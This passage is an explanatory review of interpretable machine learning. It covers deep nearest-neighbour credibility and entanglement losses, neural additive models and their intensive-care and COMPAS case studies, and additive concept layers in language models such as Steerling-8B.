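This procedure barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images, but it gave much lower scores to unfamiliar ones. When Papernot and McDaniel showed printed letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average confidence based on the network's output probabilities was 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. For CIFAR-10 photographs shown to a house-number classifier, the figures were 52% and 15%.

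The neighbours can also serve as explanations by example, an idea that Papernot and McDaniel credit to Caruana and colleagues. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst (2019) imagine a doctor who can see which past medical records support the system's diagnosis, and so doesn't have to choose between trusting the system blindly and ignoring it.

Papernot and McDaniel applied the idea to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known classifier had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had used the photograph to study bias related to skin colour. The ten nearest training images within the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours were white tennis players on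 green backgrounds. They concluded that the ball, as well as skin colour, had contributed to the first prediction. The crop is better evidence for this than the neighbours are, because the search covered only the predicted class. It could return only basketball players, and they resembled Obama's photograph in several ways at once.

Papernot and McDaniel call their method "more interpretable by design", which is only partly right. The neighbours' labels determine its prediction, but which images count as neighbours depends on the hidden layers, which are as hard to interpret as before. If the original network still made the predictions, the neighbours would be only a post-hoc explanation, as a distilled tree would be.

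Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, object that users have to choose the layer and distance measure by hand. They add that searching many layers takes a lot of computation, that distances become less useful in high-dimensional spaces, and that a poorly trained network can return misleading neighbours.

### Credibility in entangled networks

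Ideally, credibility would be high when predictions are right and low when they are wrong. Frosst and colleagues tested whether this held on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN images altered to cause mistakes. As the alterations grew stronger, credibility followed accuracy more closely in entangled networks than in ordinary ones. Maximising the triplet loss on MNIST did not produce this improvement.

Papernot and Frosst offer two hypotheses. Entangled classes may spread out and overlap in ambiguous regions, so an ambiguous image gets neighbours with different labels. Unfamiliar images may also end up further from the training data, because they lack the features that the classes share. For unfamiliar images, the evidence that entanglement helps comes largely from two-dimensional plots, in which an entangled house-number classifier put CIFAR-10 photographs in a cluster of their own. Reducing many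 dimensions to two can distort the distances between clusters.

Frosst and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained to resist altered images had more entangled convolutional layers than an ordinary one, with losses of 2.21 and 1.97 compared with 1.39 and 0.75. The layer after these was less entangled than in the ordinary network, at 0.46 compared with 1.75. Because they fixed the temperature at 100 for this comparison, a difference in the overall scale of the two networks' outputs could account for some of the gap. They explicitly do not claim that entanglement makes networks robust to altered images.

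The nearest-neighbour method has a mixed record as a defence. Sitawarin (2019) reported in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* that an attack designed for the method could make its predictions wrong. Papernot and Frosst replied that the method still gave the altered images low credibility, so a user who rejected low-credibility predictions could have caught them. They defended credibility as a warning sign, but did not show that the predictions themselves are secure.

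### Later work that pulls the classes apart

The best-known later loss related to this one, from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020), has the opposite aim. It trains networks to pull examples of the same class together and push different classes apart. The paper compared two formulas on ImageNet, a much larger image collection than any in the 2019 study. The first adds up the probabilities of picking each example of the same class before taking the logarithm, as the soft nearest neighbor loss does, and reached 67.4% accuracy. The second takes the logarithm for each of those examples separately and then averages, and reached 78.7%.

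Suppose a point has two others in its class, which it picks with probabilities 0.5 and 0.001. The first approach gives a loss of −log(0.501) = 0.69, so one close point from the same class is nearly enough. The second gives (6.91 + 0.69)/2 = 3.80, which strongly pushes the network to bring the distant point closer too.

This result suggests that the original formula is a poor choice for separating classes at scale. It does not refute the 2019 findings, because Khosla and colleagues applied their loss after the network's last layers, where Frosst and colleagues also found that classes separate. In *σ²R Loss*, La Grassa, Gallo and Landro (2020) also treated the soft nearest neighbor loss as something to minimise, and reported better results with their own loss, which pulls each example towards the centre of its class. They point out that the 2019 study did not compare against losses of that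 kind.

A more recent use is in text retrieval, where a system finds passages relevant to a query. In *Syntriever*, Kim and Baek (2025) modelled a training loss on the soft nearest neighbor loss to bring each query closer to several relevant passages, some written by a language model. They call this clustering "entanglement", which reverses the 2019 meaning. Their system improved a standard ranking score by up to 18.6% over earlier methods, but it also used synthetic passages and a second training stage, so the gain cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

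Ordinary training can also lead to neural collapse, an extreme form of separation in which the final hidden layer places all the training examples of a class at almost the same point. *Occam's model* (2025) links this to cross-entropy, which keeps falling as points move towards their class centres, even after the boundaries between classes have settled. *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, minimising a form of supervised contrastive loss also reduces each class to a single point and places these points equally far apart.

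Collapse would make explanations by example less useful. If a layer mapped all the training images of a basketball player to one point, there would be no basis for showing a user one of them instead of another, and the neighbours would add nothing to the predicted class. Entangled layers are supposed to group images by other similarities, so they could still be used to find the training images that most resemble the new one. Frosst and colleagues did not test whether people find those neighbours more informative.

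## Neural additive models: one small network for each input feature

A neural additive model (NAM) gives each input feature its own small neural network and adds up the networks' outputs. Frosst and Hinton had argued that ordinary networks are hard to understand partly because their units interact. A NAM rules out interactions between features, so a given age contributes the same amount to a patient's prediction regardless of blood pressure.

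Researchers at Google, Microsoft, Cohere, MIT and the University of Wisconsin-Madison wrote *Neural Additive Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Rishabh Agarwal of Google Brain was the first author. Rich Caruana of Microsoft, a co-author, had already worked on models of the same additive form built from decision trees.

### A prediction as a sum

NAMs belong to a family called generalized additive models (GAMs), which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1986. A GAM has the form

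g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a baseline, and each shape function f gives one feature's contribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, the link function g converts the probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If every shape function is a straight line, the model is logistic regression.

Suppose a hospital model has a baseline of −2.0, which on its own gives a 12% risk of death. A patient's age adds 0.8, blood pressure adds 0.3 and heart rate subtracts 0.5. The total is −1.4, so the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e¹·⁴), or about 20%.

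In a NAM, each shape function is a network that takes one number and returns one number, so a plot of its output at every value of the feature shows everything the network does. Someone with all the plots and the baseline could make the same predictions without the networks by reading values off the curves. A post-hoc explanation such as LIME's, by contrast, only approximates the model. Agarwal and colleagues also shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero and a positive value means "above the baseline".

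Earlier GAMs mostly used splines, which are smooth curves. Caruana and his collaborators instead built shape functions from many small decision trees, an approach now known as the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) recounts their best-known example, a model of pneumonia deaths that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern came from the way hospitals triaged those patients, and the additive form made it visible.

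### Fitting sharp jumps

Splines tend to smooth over abrupt changes in real data, and ordinary neural networks have a similar weakness. Most use ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. A large ReLU network can represent almost any curve, but it may not learn the right one in training. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability, and used that probability to draw 100 yes-or-no labels. After 10,000 passes through these data, a network with 1,024 ReLU units had learned only a fairly smooth curve. The problem went away when every update used the whole dataset, but networks normally train on small batches.

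Their remedy was the exp-centered (ExU) unit:

h(x) = f(eʷ(x − b))

To produce a slope of 55, an ordinary unit needs a weight of 55, which gradient descent takes many steps to reach. An ExU unit needs only w = 4, because e⁴ is about 55, and raising w by 0.1 steepens the slope to about 60. Because f is a ReLU capped at 1, the unit's output goes from 0 to 1 over a width of 1/55, or about 0.018. The test points were 0.020 apart, so a single unit's output could make this whole jump between neighboring points. The researchers also started w at around 3 to 4, so that training began with a jagged curve.

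Such units can easily fit noise, so the researchers used four kinds of regularisation:

- Dropout switches off random units during training.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- An output penalty keeps each feature's contribution near zero unless the data support a larger one.
- Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks at random, which encourages related features to share their contributions.

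They then averaged an ensemble of NAMs, using 20 for each test in the main comparison. Plotting each NAM's curve as a thin line shows where the curves differ, usually because there is little data there.

ExU units mattered less than their prominence in the paper suggests. Tuning selected them for only two of five datasets, intensive-care deaths and credit-card fraud. Ordinary units reached a similar AUC on the first, about 0.829, and a lower one on the second, about 0.974 compared with 0.980 for ExU units. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) ran further tests on these two datasets in *NODE-GAM* and concluded that the two kinds of unit probably have similar accuracy.

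### Accuracy against other models

*Neural Additive Models* compares NAMs with other readable models and with two black boxes: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a ten-layer neural network. The MIMIC-II task is to predict death from intensive-care records. Higher is better for AUC, while lower is better for the error on California house prices and FICO credit scores.

| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California Housing (error) | FICO (error) |
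|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The NAM beat the linear models and single trees on every dataset and roughly matched the EBM. On MIMIC-II it also matched the deep network, since a difference of 0.002 is well within the variation between test runs. The deep network predicted house prices more accurately. Prices are in units of $100,000, so its typical error was about $49,000, compared with about $56,000 for the NAM. This is probably because the effect of longitude on price depends on latitude, which a sum of separate curves cannot represent.

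(The paper describes its AUC as the area under a precision-recall curve. This is almost certainly a mislabelling, because the figures closely match the ordinary AUCs that Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, report for the same datasets.)

The NAM was no more accurate than the EBM, so its main advantage is flexibility. Gradient descent can train a NAM as part of a larger model or on several tasks at once. On six related artificial tasks, sharing networks between tasks cut the average error by 34%. In another example, a NAM trained on data from more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients estimated how each treatment's benefit varied with a patient's level of inflammation.

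### Reading the intensive-care curves

The MIMIC-II model has 17 features. Most of its curves agree with medical knowledge. The predicted risk of death rises with age, fastest above 80, and is lowest at a normal heart rate. Other curves seem to contradict medical knowledge. For example, patients with AIDS have a lower predicted risk. Doctors told the researchers that this is probably correct, because a patient admitted for AIDS has a relatively treatable condition and was not admitted for something more dangerous.

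The curve for systolic blood pressure has small drops just after 175, 200 and 225. Doctors probably begin stronger treatment at these levels, so patients just above each one do slightly better than patients just below it.

The most useful discovery was a sudden drop in predicted risk at a PF ratio of exactly 332. The PF ratio measures how well oxygen passes from the air into the blood. Most patients had no measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the average, 332. Doctors often skip the measurement when a patient seems healthy, so the patients recorded at 332 were mostly at low risk. If a hospital used the model unchanged, the model would underestimate the risk for a patient whose measured ratio really was 332, and a black-box model could learn the same error without anyone noticing.

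Agarwal and colleagues point out that users can correct a faulty curve by redrawing it. In this case, removing the dip would make the model overestimate risk for patients without a measurement, so it would be better to record missing values separately and retrain. Some parts of the curves remain unexplained, including a drop in risk at a bilirubin level near 35.

### COMPAS and the race curve

The second case uses data on the Broward County defendants at the centre of the dispute over COMPAS. The NAM predicted reoffending about as accurately as black-box models, with an AUC of 0.737. Its race curve gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white or Asian defendants. This does not show that COMPAS itself uses race, as Rudin argued about ProPublica's model.

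Agarwal and colleagues propose keeping race in the model during training and then setting its curve to zero. If developers remove race beforehand, correlated features such as the number of past offences may absorb its effect, and the bias becomes harder to see. Setting the curve to zero after training makes the model somewhat less accurate, but they suggest that it may make bail decisions fairer.

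The researchers also trained a version with separate outputs for men and women. The race curve for women differed from the one for men, and the severity of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women. The model with one output for both had mostly reflected men, who made up 81% of the data.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang and colleagues give reasons to doubt the proposal's assumption that the race curve captures the effect of race. They trained several kinds of GAM on the same data, and the best ones had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. A spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM showed almost none. The variant adds each new tree to whichever feature reduces the error most, so it relies on a few strong features and leaves little for race to explain. The standard EBM takes the features in turn and shows a larger effect.

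A NAM can divide credit among correlated features in many ways. If two features always have the same value x, a model in which the first contributes x and the second nothing makes the same predictions as one in which each contributes x/2. Deleting the first curve removes the whole effect in one model and half of it in the other. Deleting a race curve therefore removes only the part of the racial disparity that training happened to assign to it. Feature dropout tends to make a NAM spread the credit, but it does not identify a correct division.

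Removing race can also make a model's predictions worse for small groups. When Chang and colleagues retrained the EBM without race, its loss rose by 0.1% overall but by 6% for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, so the 6% figure is very uncertain.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs. On MIMIC-II, these captured the dip at 332 and the steps in blood pressure, while splines missed both. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225, so a jump can come from the method as well as from the data. The comparison did not include NAMs.

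An ensemble of NAMs shows only part of this uncertainty, because all its members come from the same training method. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, remove one source of disagreement by fixing the first layer of each network and training only the last. The training problem then has no false minima, so the result does not depend on the random starting weights, though two different kinds of GAM could still disagree. Their model for California Housing has 1,201 trainable parameters, compared with about 83,000 for a NAM.

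The curves also do not show cause and effect, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Raising a patient's blood pressure from 199 to 201 would not lower the risk of death, even though the curve falls between those values.

### What separate curves leave out

Ignoring interactions can increase a model's error far more than it did for house prices. In the NODE-GAM tests, Chang and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Every GAM with separate curves had an error of about 100 rentals. Adding functions of two features cut the error to about 50, and an unrestricted model reached 36. The strongest interaction was between the hour and whether it was a working day, since rentals peak around 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and around midday on other days.

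Leaving out interactions can also distort the curves that remain. The models with separate curves showed an implausible rise in rentals as the temperature fell below about 11°C, but the model with feature pairs did not.

But 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that a NAM with a network for every pair ran out of memory above about 100 features. In their version, the user sets the number of networks, and training chooses which feature or pair each one receives. Each network starts with a weighted mixture of all the features, and the weights gradually concentrate on one feature per input. This let them use pairs on datasets with 500 to 5,000 features, with accuracy similar to or better than that of other GAMs, though a reader may still have to examine hundreds of plots.

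In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that many pairwise plots are too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. Koike's model uses 15 components, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. On the bicycle data, its error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for one with pairs. It did worse than the EBM without pairs on house prices and wine quality. Koike did not test whether people understand the simpler plots better.

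### Additivity as a matter of degree

Another response is to let each feature's contribution vary with the other features, within limits. In *Neural Additive Experts*, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) give each feature several networks, and a gate takes all the features as input and sets the weight of each network. Each feature's plot becomes a band showing its lowest and highest possible contributions. A penalty λ reduces the differences between the networks for each feature, which narrows the band. The table shows the results on California Housing. Additivity is roughly the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that its own value explains.

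| Penalty λ | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

In the same tests, a NAM had an error of 0.572 and XGBoost had an error of 0.443. The new model therefore nearly matched XGBoost, a black box, but only when a feature's own value explained little more than half of its contribution. When the new model was strictly additive, it did no better than a NAM. Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature as the explanation, but someone who wants to know why a particular house falls near the top of a band must also study the gate.

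Di Cecco starts from an ordinary network and measures how far it is from additive. The method takes two data points, x and x̃, swaps the value of feature i between them to make two new points, and computes

Q = f(x) − f(x with i swapped) − f(x̃ with i swapped) + f(x̃)

For the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), Q is 0 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0 for the function x₁ + x₂, and 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 for x₁ × x₂. If Q is zero for every feature and every pair of points, the function is exactly additive. Adding the average of Q² to the training loss therefore discourages interactions. On California Housing, a weak penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378.

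Di Cecco also suggests that exact additivity can make curves harder to read. If a model cannot represent an interaction, its curves may become jagged to compensate, and ExU units make such curves easier to learn. On this view, a nearly additive model with smooth curves may be more interpretable than a strictly additive one. But some jumps are real, as in the intensive-care data, so jaggedness alone does not prove that an interaction is missing. A nearly additive network also loses the NAM's main guarantee, that its curves describe the model exactly.

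### Additive layers in language models

NAMs work best on tables whose columns already mean something to people. Language models receive text, where a single word rarely has a fixed effect. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to build readable structure into language models and places GAMs and NAMs among the forerunners.

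*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model built at Guide Labs that adds up concepts instead of input features. It has a layer of concepts between its main network and the final step, which scores each possible next token, or word fragment. Each score is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see which concepts raised it and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output. The team assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic labeller to mark them in over a trillion tokens.

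Steerling's sum is exact in the same sense as a NAM's, but it covers much less of the computation. A NAM's curves cover every step from the input to the prediction. In Steerling, a large conventional network first determines how active each concept is, and the sum starts from those concepts. Part of the prediction can also bypass the named concepts.

Researchers disagree about how much such designs reduce a model's performance. Gao and colleagues warn that forcing a model's internal representations to match human concepts may limit what it can express, which they call an "alignment tax". Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design" and report that their interpretable language models match equivalent opaque ones. Madsen and colleagues found a small loss in performance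 that did not grow with the computing power used for training, and Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size.

That 10% gap is a poor measure of how much interpretability reduces performance, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison of models trained with and without the concept layer is better evidence, and it suggests that interpretability does reduce performance slightly. Performance also depends on how strictly a design limits the model to named concepts. Barbiero and colleagues require that the concepts a person understands determine the output, and Steerling's unnamed components can break this rule. Gao and colleagues describe designs with such a side channel as trading some faithfulness for capability.
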